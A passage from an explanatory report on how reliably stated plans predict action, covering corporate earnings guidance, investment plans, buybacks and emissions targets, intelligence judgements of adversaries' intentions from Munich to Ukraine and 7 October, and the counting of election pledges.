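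State-based guidance doesn't fully remove the problem. RBA staff warned in 2026 that people may still infer a date if the bank's forecasts show when it expects its conditions to be met. Guidance is meant to influence the interest rates people expect, and the staff also noted that it has little effect on them when it carries too many qualifications.

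## Company guidance on earnings, investment and targets

A company's forecasts can fail in more ways than a central bank's forecasts of its own interest rate, because the bank sets that rate, while a company controls what it spends but not what its customers buy. The consequences of a miss for the company depend on the kind of statement it made.

| Statement | Usual horizon | What a miss costs |
|---|---|---|
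| Earnings guidance | A quarter to a year | Often a lower share price, and sometimes the chief executive's bonus or job |
| Investment plan reported to a survey | Up to 18 months | Nothing, because outsiders mostly see only totals |
| Share repurchase programme | Up to about three years | No legal penalty, though American investors can now see the shortfall |
| Emissions target | Several years to several decades | Usually nothing that researchers can detect |

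### Two ways to meet an earnings forecast

Many listed American companies publish guidance alongside their quarterly results, though no law requires it. A company might say it expects to earn between $2.00 and $2.20 a share this year, then raise, cut or withdraw that range later. Stock analysts move their own forecasts towards the company's, so the guidance helps set the standard investors use to judge the results.

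*Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes* (Jiang, Kim and Lu, 2025) cites accounting research that links missed earnings targets to falling share prices, bad press, and chief executives losing bonuses and jobs.

Managers therefore have good reason to make the forecast and the result agree, and they can adjust either. If the pump firm privately expects to earn 2.10 dollars a share, it can forecast 2.00 so that an ordinary year looks like a success. If sales then weaken and it is heading for 1.95, it can ship January's orders in December, put off maintenance, or assume that fewer customers will fail to pay. Some of this is legal, and much of it takes earnings from the following year. When Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal surveyed about 400 American financial executives for a 2005 paper, roughly 80 percent said they would cut spending on areas such as research,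 advertising and maintenance to meet an earnings target.

A company that always meets its guidance may be cautious or good at accounting rather than especially good at forecasting. An outsider can still use the guidance by adding the margin by which the company usually beats it.

Guidance becomes more accurate as the year goes on, largely because less of the year is left to forecast. If a firm's typical error is 5 cents for each quarter, and the errors are independent, its typical error for the whole year is 10 cents in January and 5 cents after three quarters. A recession would affect several quarters at once and make the January error larger.

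Finance chiefs' forecasts of their firms' earnings a year ahead are close on average but often far off for a single firm. Gennaioli, Ma and Shleifer (2016), in *Expectations and Investment*, matched finance chiefs' survey answers from 2005 to 2012 with their firms' later results. On average, they expected earnings to grow by 7 percent over 12 months, and earnings grew by 9 percent. But actual growth had a standard deviation of 48 percentage points across firms and years, against 19 for the forecasts, so the typical error for a single firm must have been at least 29 points, even if the forecasts ranked the firms perfectly. The errors were also predictable from past profits, partly because the finance chiefs seem to have expected recent trends to continue. Public guidance may be more accurate, since these were survey answers and the period includes the financial crisis.

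### Ranges that are too narrow

Finance chiefs also overestimate how precise their forecasts are. For *Managerial Miscalibration*, Ben-David, Graham and Harvey (2013) asked financial executives every quarter from 2001 to 2011 to predict the coming year's return on the S&P 500, an index of large American companies' shares. Each executive also gave a low figure that the return had a 1-in-10 chance of falling below and a high figure that it had a 1-in-10 chance of exceeding. About 80 percent of returns should have landed between the two. Across more than 13,300 forecasts, only 36 percent did, and even in the calmest quarters the share was only 59 percent.

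The average range was 14.5 percentage points wide. The middle 80 percent of historical annual returns covered 42.2 points, so the executives needed ranges almost three times as wide. *The Persistence of Miscalibration* reports that finance chiefs widened their ranges after a miss, but still left them too narrow.

The 36 percent figure does not carry over to a company's guidance about itself, because finance chiefs don't control the stock market and one crash can spoil hundreds of forecasts at once. But company guidance may also be overconfident, since executives who were overconfident about the market were also overconfident about their own firms' projects, and their firms tended to invest and borrow more. When a company publishes an earnings range, a forecaster should check how often its past results fell inside such ranges before treating the ends as limits.

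### What American law does to the wording

An American company that publishes a forecast and misses it may face a lawsuit from shareholders who say it misled them. The Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995 reduced this risk by creating a "safe harbour" for forward-looking statements, including forecasts of earnings and capital spending and management's plans for future operations. The act protects a company from private lawsuits over such a statement in either of two main situations:

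- The company labelled the statement as forward-looking and attached meaningful warnings about what could make the result differ.
- The shareholders cannot prove that the speaker knew the statement was false or misleading.

Several federal appeals courts have read these as true alternatives, so adequate warnings can protect even a speaker who had doubts. The safe harbour does not cover a company's initial public offering or its audited accounts, and it does not stop the government from suing.

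The law makes companies more willing to publish forecasts, but it also leads them to write "we expect" instead of "we will" and to add a long list of risks. Companies attach this list whether they are certain of a plan or privately doubt it, so the list is little help in judging how likely the plan is to happen. A risk that appears for the first time this year is more informative.

The safe harbour also doesn't protect statements about the present or the past. Shareholders will struggle to sue the pump firm if it says it plans to open a factory and later changes its mind, but they have a much better case if it falsely says it has signed a contract with a builder. A forecaster reading a press release should therefore put more weight on what the company says it has done than on what it says it will do.

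The act imposes no duty to update a forecast, so a company that says nothing in June about its January guidance has not necessarily confirmed it.

Some companies withdraw guidance openly. In May 2025, Ford suspended its forecast for the year, citing uncertainty over new American tariffs. In April, United Airlines had instead published one earnings forecast for a stable economy (11.50 to 13.50 dollars a share) and another for a recession (7 to 9 dollars). Outsiders could apply their own odds to this state-based guidance. Someone who put the chance of a recession at 40 percent would have expected 10.70 dollars a share, using the middle of each range. If firms withdraw the forecasts they are about to miss, the remaining forecasts will make guidance look more accurate than it is.

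### Investment plans

Companies decide for themselves how much to invest, so their spending plans should be more accurate than their earnings forecasts. Across the whole economy, these plans predict investment quite well. Lamont (2000), in *Investment Plans and Stock Returns*, used a US government survey of firms' capital spending plans. Plans at the start of the year explained more than three quarters of the variation in investment growth between 1948 and 1993. Lamont also found that firms tended to spend more than planned in years when profits were high, which is how a firm with steady goals and a stable reaction function would behave.

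In the survey of finance chiefs, planned and actual growth in total investment had a correlation of 0.78, so the plans explained about 61 percent of the variation in actual growth. Plans look more accurate in the totals than they are for individual firms, because one firm's overspending offsets another's cancelled project. Among individual firms, actual spending growth had a standard deviation of 53 percentage points, compared with 23 for planned growth.

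Investment plans also reflect errors in the profit forecasts behind them. When finance chiefs as a group expected earnings growth to be 1 percentage point higher, they planned about 0.6 of a point more investment growth, and actual investment growth rose by about as much. Gennaioli and colleagues cite related work in which high investment across the economy came before disappointing earnings. Forecasters may need to give less weight to ambitious plans made after several good years, since the optimism behind them is less likely to last.

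#### Correcting plans with a realisation ratio

Australia's official survey of capital spending shows how a forecaster can correct consistent errors in firms' spending plans. The Australian Bureau of Statistics asks firms about their capital spending for each July-to-June financial year. It publishes the first estimate in February, before the year begins, and updates it each quarter until the seventh estimate gives the final figure.

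The realisation ratio is actual spending divided by expected spending. CEIC's *Australia Private New Capital Expenditure* gives a median ratio of 1.265 for first estimates between 1989 and 2020, so in a typical year firms spent about a quarter more than they had first said they would. The ratio was lowest in 2013, at 0.97, and highest in 2006, at 1.59.

Unlike firms that announce factories, firms that report their spending plans to a statistics office gain nothing by exaggerating. The Reserve Bank of Australia's *Realisation Ratios in the Capital Expenditure Survey* (2013) suggests that some forget to include the cost of replacing worn-out machinery, and that small firms may report only spending they are fairly sure of. In Manski's terms, a small firm may not say yes until it thinks the spending is well over 50 percent likely.

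The bank's economists tested five ways to correct the estimates. Multiplying by the long-run average ratio generally worked better than using the average of the previous five years, the previous year's ratio, or either of two statistical models, one of which included current business conditions. Ratios varied with the state of the economy, but probably because of changes that came after firms had answered, which forecasters could not have used. The Australian Bureau of Statistics had already warned in *Private New Capital Expenditure and Expected Expenditure, Australia, Sep 2009* (2009) that five-year averages blur turning points.

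The corrected plans predicted mining investment better than assuming it would grow at its historical average rate. For other industries, the first three estimates did no better than that assumption, partly because the survey covers less of those industries' spending.

Recent figures show both the value and the limits of the correction. In February 2025, Australian firms first estimated that they would spend 148.0 billion Australian dollars on capital investment in 2025–26, according to investingLive's *Australian Q3 headline capex -0.2% q/q (expected +0.8%)* (2025). They spent 210.0 billion, according to the financial news service Newsquawk.

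| Forecast available in February 2025 | Billion dollars | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| Firms' plans as stated | 148.0 | 62.0 |
| No change from the latest estimate for 2024–25 | 183.4 | 26.6 |
| Firms' plans multiplied by the median ratio | 187.2 | 22.8 |

The correction removed almost two thirds of the error, but the result was only slightly better than assuming no change. Plans for the new year were 1.8 percent above the equivalent plans a year earlier, while actual spending rose by 11.3 percent. The Australian Bureau of Statistics' *New capital expenditure down 3.6 per cent in June* (2026) describes record spending on data centre equipment in early 2026, which probably accounts for part of the error. Firms had also raised their plans for 2026–27 by 15.5 percent in one quarter, again led by data centres and renewable energy. A correction based on a long-run ratio works badly when one industry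 starts growing in a way it hasn't before.

### Share repurchase programmes

Investors usually react positively when a company announces that it will buy back some of its shares on the open market, because this often suggests that managers think the shares are cheap. The announcement allows the company to buy the shares but does not oblige it to.

Most companies that announce share buybacks go on to buy a large part of what they announced. Stephens and Weisbach (1998), in *Actual Share Reacquisitions in Open-Market Repurchase Programs*, studied 450 programmes from 1981 to 1990 and found that firms bought on average 74 to 82 percent of the announced shares within three years. Some firms bought several times what they had announced, and others only a small fraction.

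Firms bought back more shares after their share price fell and when they had more cash coming in. Many of these announcements therefore look like conditional plans to buy if the shares stay cheap and the company has the cash. To predict whether a company will finish its buyback programme, a forecaster should follow its share price and cash flow as well as its announcement.

At first, outsiders had trouble telling whether companies had bought back any shares. From January 2004, the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial markets regulator, required companies to disclose their buybacks in quarterly and annual reports. Simkovic (2007), in *The Effect of Enhanced Disclosure on Open Market Stock Repurchases*, followed 365 buyback programmes announced that year and found that companies had become more likely to complete them and did so faster.

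Disclosure may have pushed companies to complete the programmes they announced. It may also have discouraged companies that never meant to buy from announcing one, which would raise the completion rate without anyone buying an extra share. Comparing one period with another can't separate these effects from each other, or from changes in share prices and profits. Either effect, though, gives forecasters more reason to believe an announcement.

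### Emissions targets that fell due in 2020

Jiang and colleagues examined 1,041 firms that had promised to cut their greenhouse gas emissions by 2020. They took the targets from CDP, an organisation that collects companies' climate disclosures. They included only targets that ran for more than three years and covered most of a firm's direct emissions or those from the energy it bought. Of these firms, 633 reported meeting their targets, 88 reported missing them, and 320 stopped mentioning theirs and never disclosed the outcome.

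When 2020 arrived, Finnair's financial statements did not mention its target for that year, according to Columbia News Service's *How Companies are Shifting Climate Goalposts and Evading Accountability* (2025). The airline had set new targets for 2025 and 2045.

The success rate depends heavily on what a scorer does with the missing firms:

| Treatment of the 320 firms | Share of firms that met their targets |
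|---|---|
| Leave them out | 88% |
| Count them all as misses | 61% |
| Assume that 37 percent of them succeeded | 72% |

The researchers got the 37 percent figure by comparing vanished targets for total emissions with the firms' disclosed emissions. They found that 63 percent of these targets would have been missed. The 72 percent estimate assumes that the other vanished targets fared similarly.

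Some of the missing firms had replaced their targets with more ambitious ones, so not all of them were hiding a failure. But the missing firms were more likely than the successful ones to have been behind schedule in earlier years. Covid does not explain most of the disappearances, as only 15 percent of the missing firms dropped their targets in 2020. Only two energy firms reported failing to meet their targets, but about 39 percent had dropped theirs, the highest share of any industry.

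Without a base rate from similar firms that set no target, these figures are also of little use in judging whether the targets changed anything. Some firms would have cut their emissions anyway, and lower activity during the pandemic probably helped others meet their targets.

Firms that missed their targets faced almost no penalty. Jiang and colleagues found no significant effect on share prices, how favourably the media covered the firms' environmental record, shareholders' proposals or environmental ratings. Only 3 of the 88 failures received any press coverage, and all 3 firms had admitted the failure themselves. Yet announcing a target had brought firms better media coverage and better ratings, and the researchers call the combination a possible "free lunch".

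Two cases suggest that missing a target can hurt a company's share price when the miss is publicized. Shares of FedEx and Kraft Heinz did about 4 and 6 percent worse than expected, respectively, in the roughly two weeks after news articles about their missed targets. Two cases are too few to show that the articles caused this, but if they did, investors punished the companies that had been honest.

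### Horizon, money and someone to check

These four records can't be ranked against each other, because the repurchase figure counts shares, the emissions figure counts firms, and long-term statements also tend to be the ones nobody checks. Comparing statements of the same kind gives better clues about when companies follow through.

Australian firms' later estimates of their spending are more accurate than their early ones. Spending in 2025–26 was 42 percent above the first estimate but only 1 percent above the sixth. Part of that improvement is automatic, because from the fourth estimate onwards the figures include money that firms have already spent.

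Targets to reach net-zero emissions by 2050 are at the other extreme. Dietz and Hastreiter (2026) point out that it isn't obvious whether such a target should change what a company does soon. A firm that has done little may have set the target for show, or it may sensibly be waiting to see which technologies work. A forecaster can learn more from whether the firm has set an earlier target and budgeted for it.

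Companies are also more likely to carry out investment plans when they have already committed money to them. Investment takes time, so much of this year's spending follows from decisions made last year, and stopping halfway can waste what has been spent. With share repurchases, the commitment can be legal. In a tender offer, a company commits itself to buying a set number of shares from investors who accept its terms, while an open-market programme leaves it free to stop.

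The evidence on outside checks is more mixed. Repurchase completion rose after the SEC required disclosure, and firms with more press coverage of their emissions met more of their targets and dropped fewer. But firms in countries with mandatory environmental disclosure or carbon pricing reported fewer successes, because more of their targets disappeared. Jiang and colleagues suggest that firms under pressure may lose less by dropping a target than by missing it, or that firms elsewhere may report successes less reliably. Either way, a forecaster should save each target, the starting figure and the date when the company announces the target, because the company may later remove all three.

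## Intelligence archives and post-mortems on adversaries' intentions

A government planning an attack has much stronger reasons to mislead than a company dropping a climate target, so officials trying to predict the attack have to start from statements that may be lies. Archives show how officials formed their judgements, and inquiries after surprise attacks show which evidence they discounted. Both help in deciding which statements deserve weight, though neither gives a follow-through rate like the ones for share repurchases or emissions targets.

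### Capabilities or intentions

Some strategists hold that a state should judge a rival by its capabilities, meaning its troops, weapons and supplies. Armies are hard to hide because they live in known garrisons and have to train. They also take years to build, while a leader can change his mind in an afternoon. The political scientist John Mearsheimer argues that states must assume the worst about one another's intentions, so a rival's power is the main guide to how aggressive it will be.

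Others reply that capabilities rule out very little. France could do Britain terrible damage with its nuclear weapons, but British planners don't expect it to. A state that arms against every neighbour able to hurt it will spend money on the wrong threats, and may frighten those neighbours into arming too.

Both sides are describing part of the same calculation:

probability of attack = probability that the rival can attack × probability that it chooses to, if it can

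If a rival has no ships for an invasion, the first term is close to 0 and the rival's speeches hardly matter to the forecast. Once it has enough ships, the first term is close to 1, so counting more ships adds little and the forecast depends on what the rival will choose.

As a compromise, forecasters can infer intentions from costly behaviour, such as joining a war or accepting a treaty with inspections, following Fearon's logic of costly signals. They still have to separate intentions from goals, because a state can want a province for decades without planning to take it. The analyst Frank Stech called for such distinctions in a 1980 report, which the Nautilus Institute's *Political and Military Intention Estimation* (2012) summarises. Three decades later, according to the foreword to Air University's *From the Mind to the Feet* (2011), a collection of essays for American defence officials,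 nearly everyone considered intent essential, but no coherent body of research addressed it.

### What leaders and agencies paid attention to

*In the Eye of the Beholder* (Yarhi-Milo, 2013) is the most thorough archival study of the question. Yarhi-Milo reviewed more than 30,000 documents and intelligence reports and interviewed former officials. Her three cases were British views of Nazi Germany in the 1930s, the Carter administration's views of the Soviet Union from 1977 to 1980, and the Reagan administration's views of the Soviet Union as the Cold War ended. In each case she checked whether judgements changed when a given indicator changed, and whether officials cited that indicator as their reason.

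| Explanation | What observers should watch | What the archives showed |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | Growth or cuts in the rival's forces | Described intelligence agencies well and political leaders badly |
| Costly behaviour | Invasions, withdrawals and binding agreements | Changed some leaders' minds, but leaders disagreed about what the acts meant |
| Selective attention | Leaders watch what is vivid or fits their beliefs, and agencies watch what they are best at measuring | Fitted the evidence best |

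Neville Chamberlain, the British prime minister, met Adolf Hitler three times during the crisis of September 1938 over the Sudetenland, a German-speaking part of Czechoslovakia. Hitler assured him he did not want the rest of the country. Chamberlain wrote to his sister that Hitler seemed "a man who could be relied upon when he had given his word". Some of Chamberlain's ministers thought Hitler's record of broken promises was better evidence than his assurances. In March 1939 German troops occupied what was left of Czechoslovakia, and Chamberlain told the cabinet that nobody could rely on any Nazi assurance.

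Britain's military chiefs tracked German rearmament and inferred from it when Germany would dare to fight. In April 1938 they estimated that Germany would not be ready for war before January 1942. That November the British military attaché in Berlin, also reasoning from readiness, expected war in the autumn of 1939, when the German army would reach its peak. War began in September 1939, close to the attaché's forecast. The two forecasts differed by more than two years even though both were based on German capabilities.

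American officials disagreed just as much about Soviet actions. President Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, was quick to read Soviet interventions abroad as signs of hostile plans. The secretary of state, Cyrus Vance, thought the Soviet Union was merely taking opportunities as they arose, and he kept that view even after it invaded Afghanistan in December 1979. The invasion drastically changed Carter's view. A few years later, private meetings with the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev helped persuade President Reagan that Soviet intentions had changed. His defence secretary, Caspar Weinberger, remained unpersuaded even by concessions that required substantial sacrifices from the Soviet Union.

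The intelligence agencies, meanwhile, continued to focus on Soviet military forces. Yarhi-Milo points out that their reasoning was sometimes circular, because they used assumptions about Soviet intentions to estimate what forces the Soviet Union would build, then inferred its intentions from those estimates. She found no sign that leaders in either American case relied on the agencies' joint estimates to judge Soviet intentions.

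Yarhi-Milo deliberately did not assess how often the observers were right, because that would require knowing what Hitler and the Soviet leaders believed they intended. Robert Vansittart of the British Foreign Office, one of the officials she studied, distrusted Germany from the start and read each new event as confirmation. Weinberger did much the same with the Soviet Union. Vansittart turned out to be right, while Weinberger's view of Gorbachev now looks mistaken, so the same stubbornness can look like good or bad judgment depending on the adversary. Her cases also all involve democracies judging non-democracies, because the non-democracies' archives were too sparse to use.

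*The Credibility of Public and Private Signals* (Katagiri and Min, 2018) statistically analysed more than 18,000 declassified documents from the Berlin Crisis of 1958 to 1963. Soviet actions had the most influence on the White House's view of Soviet resolve, followed by private statements and then public ones, which were also noisier. This study, too, measures influence rather than accuracy, but its findings should worry forecasters outside government, who usually have only the public statements.

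### Crimea, Syria and Ukraine

For Russia's three interventions between 2014 and 2022, researchers can compare what Russian leaders said with how foreign officials interpreted it. Bick and Potter (2026), in *Recalibrating U.S. Intelligence Strategy for an Uncertain Global Order*, argue that the leaders announced their aims well in advance each time.

| Case | What Russian leaders had said | What American officials thought |
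|---|---|---|
| Crimea, 2014 | Russia would act to stop Ukraine drifting towards the West | They did not expect Russia to annex the territory |
| Syria, 2015 | President Assad's government had to survive, and its collapse would threaten Russia | Russia would send supplies and money but would not join the war itself |
| Ukraine, 2022 | In an essay in the summer of 2021, Putin wrote of the "historical unity" of Russians and Ukrainians | The essay was alarming but did not show that an invasion was coming |

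On their account, officials in the first two cases relied too much on precedent and underestimated how much risk President Putin would take once other methods had failed.

One of their examples needs correcting. They report that in 2003 Putin threatened Ukraine's president, Viktor Yanukovych, with the occupation of Crimea and the Donbas if he signed an association agreement with the European Union. But Yanukovych became president only in 2010, and the dispute over the agreement came to a head in 2013. The threat, if Putin made it, therefore probably came months, not a decade, before the annexation. That makes it a better warning of what was about to happen but weaker evidence that leaders' words predict their actions over long horizons. The threat was also private, so an ordinary forecaster could not have used it.

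In 2021 American intelligence correctly concluded that Russia was planning to invade Ukraine, but Putin's essay did not settle the question. OPB's *Path to war in Ukraine was laid in months of plans, warnings* (2022) reports that by October the White House had several worrying strands of intelligence, including troop movements. By early November some 90,000 Russian troops were near the border. The buildup alone was ambiguous, because Russia had also massed troops there in the spring without invading. Bick and Potter write that specific intelligence about Moscow's plans made the difference. The BBC's *Ukraine* describes London and Washington watching those plans take final shape. In early November the CIA director, William Burns, went to Moscow to warn that Washington knew about them.

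How the agencies learned of the plans is still partly guesswork. Former intelligence officials told The Intercept (2022) that they doubted the United States could read Putin's own communications. They thought it more likely that it had intercepted messages among other officials and officers, more of whom became involved as Putin issued orders. If so, the invasion became easier to predict as Putin turned a private idea into orders, because many people had to know the plan to carry it out.

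Supplies also gave clues to Russia's intentions. JISS's *Behavior Over Mind*, an article from an Israeli security think tank, notes that Russia moved fuel, ammunition, medical support and bridging equipment closer to Ukraine while its officials spoke of restraint. Reports in January and February 2022 mentioned blood supplies, which an army needs much more for a war than for an exercise.

### How far to trust a leader's long-run aims

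Bick and Potter conclude that leaders' statements about their ultimate aims are often a durable guide, while their statements about timing, scale and methods are often deceptive. Putin assured President Obama that Russia would not seize Crimea. Days before the 2022 invasion, he told the German chancellor, Olaf Scholz, that he would pull troops back. Both assurances about the near future were false, but his aim of keeping Ukraine out of the West had been consistent for years.

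They accept that discounting rhetoric has often been reasonable, since leaders bluff and analysts have limited time. But they think it has become riskier as international institutions weaken and power concentrates in individual rulers, whose supporters may treat a stated aim as a commitment. They also recommend watching how leaders talk about history. More frequent references to past humiliations or triumphs, for example, may mean a leader has become more willing to take risks.

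Bick's inside knowledge of the Ukrainian case gives his account authority, though he is also assessing work close to his own. A book review from NDU Press (2025) describes his account of the White House "tiger team" that worked full time in late 2021 on how likely an invasion was and how the United States might respond.

The women in the fertility survey also predicted what they would do more reliably than when they would do it. But they got the timing wrong because of events they hadn't expected, whereas Putin gave false assurances because he benefited from surprise.

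Knowing an actor's aim, however, does little to help predict which action it will take. Russia could have tried to preserve Assad's government with loans, weapons, advisers or its own air force. American officials who expected one of the first three understood the aim but misjudged the means. By Bick and Potter's own account, statements are least reliable about means.

Forecasters can't estimate the probability of action in a particular year from a long-held aim alone. Unification with Taiwan has been a declared aim of the Chinese Communist Party since 1949, and anyone who forecast an invasion each year from that aim alone would have been wrong more than 70 times. The aim is a good reason to consider an invasion possible and to watch for preparations, but a forecaster needs evidence of those preparations to judge whether it will happen next year.

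### The plan that Israel had already read

On 7 October 2023 Hamas, the Palestinian group that governed Gaza, attacked southern Israel. Well before the attack, Israeli intelligence had obtained a detailed Hamas plan for an offensive, which Israelis called "Jericho Wall". JISS reports that analysts judged the plan aspirational, so they did not use it as a scenario to guide what they looked for. The Jerusalem Post's *High Court clears publication of identity of Gaza Division intelligence officer* reports that the division's intelligence officer firmly rejected the possibility that Hamas would carry out the plan.

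Israeli officials discounted the plan because many of them thought that Hamas was afraid of another war and wanted to concentrate on governing Gaza. They interpreted warning signs in line with that belief, which Hamas had encouraged. Walla's *תוכנית ההונאה של חמאס* (2026) reports on a study of captured documents, which describe an effort to persuade Israel that Hamas preferred economic arrangements to confrontation. Hamas also drew attention towards the West Bank and disguised its preparations as exercises.

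JISS argues from cases like this that analysts should start with behaviour, giving most weight to acts that are expensive and hard to reverse, such as long training programmes, major purchases and lasting deployments. They should then check whether independent signs agree before considering speeches and diplomatic messages. Under this approach, analysts would use a captured plan to decide what to look for, but not as proof. If a plan requires fighters to break through a fence in many places at once, analysts can check whether anyone is practising that and buying the equipment. JISS also wants every assessment to specify what evidence would change it.

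This advice is partly compatible with Bick and Potter's. Hamas's long-run hostility to Israel was public, while the signs of moderation concerned its immediate plans. An analyst who trusted the long-run aim and distrusted the short-run reassurance would have taken the captured plan more seriously. But Bick and Potter would give leaders' words more weight at the outset, whereas JISS would consider them last.

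The hardest problem for the behaviour-first approach is that an adversary can fake behaviour too. If a force rehearses an assault every few months and then goes home, what looks like another rehearsal gives little warning, even when it is the start of a real attack. JISS answers that deception takes more resources when an adversary has to keep it up across many channels, so analysts should look for persistence and for resources that it can't recover. This test works better for Russian field hospitals than for a militia whose rehearsals take the same resources whether or not it means to attack, so an analyst watching such a militia still needs some view of what it wants.

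The record of this failure is also unfinished. A Jerusalem Post editorial, *The Israeli delay of an Oct. 7 inquiry serves to postpone responsibility*, criticises the delay in investigating it. Israel National News' *October 7th massacre* (2026) quotes Roni Numa, a reserve general charged with investigating the failures, who blames reliance on technology. Prime Minister Netanyahu has published his own 55-page account, much of which the journalists ברגמן and רובוביץ' (2026) reject in *המסמך שפרסם נתניהו עמוס בשקרים וסילופים. ואנחנו חושפים אותם אחד-אחד*. They write that the Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence agency, had concluded that Hamas was not deterred, and that the captured plan did reach Netanyahu. If they are right, Israel's leaders had conflicting assessments in front of them, much as Chamberlain did, rather than one shared mistaken belief.

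### When the adversary changes its plan

Half a century earlier, in October 1973, Israel had suffered another surprise attack. Its analysts had believed that Egypt would not go to war until it could strike Israel's airfields with long-range aircraft or missiles, and that Syria would not attack without Egypt. They may once have been right about the enemy's plan, but the official inquiry, the Agranat Commission, later found that their belief had become a fixed assumption. Analysts explained away troop movements as bluff, bargaining or routine.

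The belief described a conditional plan, and for a time it seems to have been a fair account of Egyptian thinking. But in October 1972 President Anwar Sadat told his senior commanders to prepare for a limited war with the weapons they already had, and Egypt and Syria attacked a year later. Israel's analysts were watching for a condition that Sadat had dropped, so more information about the old plan would only have made them more confident in the wrong forecast.

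False alarms made the new plan harder to detect. Israel went on alert in the spring of 1973, when war also seemed possible, but no attack came. By October, the analysts who had doubted the earlier warning could point out that they had been right.

American analysts had no precedent to alert them to the Soviet plan to put nuclear missiles in Cuba in 1962. In an intelligence estimate dated 19 September, since declassified, they acknowledged that such a deployment would bring the Soviet Union a military advantage, but judged it unlikely because it would go against Soviet practice and involve far more risk than Soviet leaders had previously accepted. The Soviets also insisted that the weapons they were sending to Cuba were defensive. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev had decided on the deployment in the spring, and the first missiles had already arrived when the estimate appeared. An American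 spy plane photographed them on 14 October.

John McCone, the director of the CIA, had suspected in August that the Soviet Union was putting nuclear missiles in Cuba. He reasoned from its behaviour that it would not install expensive anti-aircraft missiles there unless they protected something important. He was right, but his colleagues' rule had served them well until that year. If they had written the same estimate in March, it would have described Khrushchev's intentions correctly, because he had not yet decided to send the nuclear missiles.

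In both cases the evidence about intentions had gone out of date without anyone noticing. A forecaster should record the date of each piece of evidence about an actor's plan and how easily the actor could have changed the plan since. In Egypt's case, that would have meant asking at least once a year whether any evidence still showed that Sadat was waiting for his bombers.

### Can anyone know a great power's intentions?

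Because governments can hide their plans and later change them, Rosato thinks such efforts can never give great powers confidence in one another's peaceful intentions. In his International Security brief he also considers the indirect ways of working out a rival's plans, and rejects them one by one:

- A state's type of government or ideology is a poor guide, because democracies also use force and states with similar ideologies have fought each other.
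- Arms reductions could be reassuring, but great powers rarely make large ones, since these could leave them exposed.
- Membership of international institutions proves little, because powerful states can break the rules without punishment.
- Past behaviour is informative only if the leader, the goals and the circumstances all stay the same, which they seldom do.

Rosato's 2021 book tests the argument on five relationships in which other scholars believed great powers had come to trust each other. The cases Irfan (2023) lists in *Sebastian Rosato, Intentions in Great Power Politics* include Germany and Russia from 1871 to 1890, Britain and the United States from 1895 to 1906, Japan and the United States from 1919 to 1930, and the two superpowers at the end of the Cold War. Rosato finds that the governments remained acutely uncertain about each other throughout. Irfan is largely persuaded,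 but asks how an intention, which exists in a person's mind, can belong to a state run by many people. He also doubts that the Soviet Union was still enough of a great power at the end of the Cold War to be a fair test.

Four scholars replied to Rosato's original article in *Correspondence* (Glaser, Kydd and colleagues, 2015). A forecaster could reply that confidence is the wrong standard, because a probability can be useful well short of certainty. A government that raises its estimate of the chance of an attack from 2 percent to 60 percent has learned a great deal, even though it remains unsure. American officials did something like this in the autumn of 2021.

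A forecaster who predicted no war between the pairs of countries Rosato studied would have been right for the periods he covered, however anxious their governments were. But Japan attacked the United States 11 years after their period ended in 1930, and Germany and Russia went to war 24 years after theirs ended in 1890. These cases therefore suggest that his pessimism is much better founded over decades than over a year or two. Most policy forecasts fall between those horizons, and his argument gives no way to tell how quickly intentions become obsolete.

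Uncertainty also does not mean that states have to assume the worst. Yarhi-Milo found that leaders did not routinely do so. They tried to work out what their rivals wanted, and sometimes came to see them as less threatening, as Reagan did.

### Why surprises exaggerate the failures

Inquiries follow disasters, so anyone who reads only inquiries will see threats that officials wrongly ignored and reassurances that turned out to be lies. This is the problem of selecting cases by their outcome. To illustrate with invented numbers how large its effect can be, suppose researchers examined 1,000 tense years between pairs of hostile states and recorded in each whether a leader had publicly threatened force and whether an attack followed.

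| | Attack | No attack | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader had threatened force | 8 | 192 | 200 |
| Leader had not threatened force | 2 | 798 | 800 |

The inquiries would cover only the ten attacks. Investigators would find that leaders had announced their hostility before eight of them, and might conclude that officials should take such threats at face value. But no attack followed 192 of the 200 threats, so an official who dismissed every threat would have been right 96 percent of the time. The threats were still useful, because an attack was 16 times as likely after a threat (4 percent) as without one (0.25 percent). After a threat, a good forecaster would have raised the probability of an attack a lot but still expected none.

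The same selection effect makes leaders' reassurances look less reliable than they are. Putin's assurances to Obama and Scholz are famous because he broke them. When a leader denies planning an attack and then doesn't attack, the denial was true, but nobody investigates it. The 1,000 invented years would contain hundreds of such denials.

Hindsight also makes the warnings look clearer. A leader who has been in power for 20 years has said many things, and after an invasion it is easy to pick out the speeches that pointed to it. Before the invasion, analysts also had the speeches that pointed elsewhere. Bick and Potter's account of Russia is open to this objection because they start with interventions that happened and look back for matching statements.

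The record also undercounts correct forecasts. If Burns's warning in Moscow had persuaded Putin to call off the invasion, the forecast of an attack would now look like a false alarm. Governments may keep successful warnings secret to protect their sources, while failures are harder to hide.

A fairer test would list every threat and assurance from a given period before anyone looked at the results. The Berlin documents that Katagiri and Min assembled could be a starting point, since they cover several years of Soviet statements regardless of outcome. Khrushchev demanded in November 1958 that the Western powers settle the status of Berlin within six months, and in June 1961 he set a new deadline for the end of that year. A list of surprise attacks would leave out both ultimatums, because he let the deadlines pass without carrying out his threat to sign a separate peace treaty with East Germany.

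## Election pledges and national AI strategies

Researchers who study election promises list every promise in a party's manifesto that an outsider could check, then find out what happened to each one. Thomson, Royed and colleagues (2017) did this for more than 20,000 pledges from 57 campaigns in 12 countries in *The Fulfillment of Parties' Election Pledges*. A fair test of threats between states would also start from a complete list.

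### How researchers count pledges

In their study, a pledge commits a party to one specific action or outcome, and researchers can later determine whether it happened. Firm wording is neither necessary nor sufficient. "We support" counts if it refers to a particular tax cut, while "we will ensure that our government shows respect for families" doesn't count, because nobody could test it.

Specialists on each country then used laws, decrees, budgets and other data to mark each pledge as fully, partly or not fulfilled. If a party promised to cut a tax from 25 to 20 percent but cut it only to 23, the pledge counted as partly fulfilled. The specialists on Italy and Spain recorded only whether each pledge was at least partly fulfilled, so the main results use that looser standard.

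In a longer draft of the study (Thomson, Royed and colleagues, 2016), nine of the coders read part of the same Canadian manifesto and found 99 pledges between them. On average, any two coders both picked out 74 percent of these. When seven researchers judged whether 40 pledges had been fulfilled, pairs of them agreed 93 percent of the time. But the specialist on each country had already gathered the evidence for the others, so the 93 percent doesn't show whether a second specialist would have found the same evidence.

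### How many pledges governments keep

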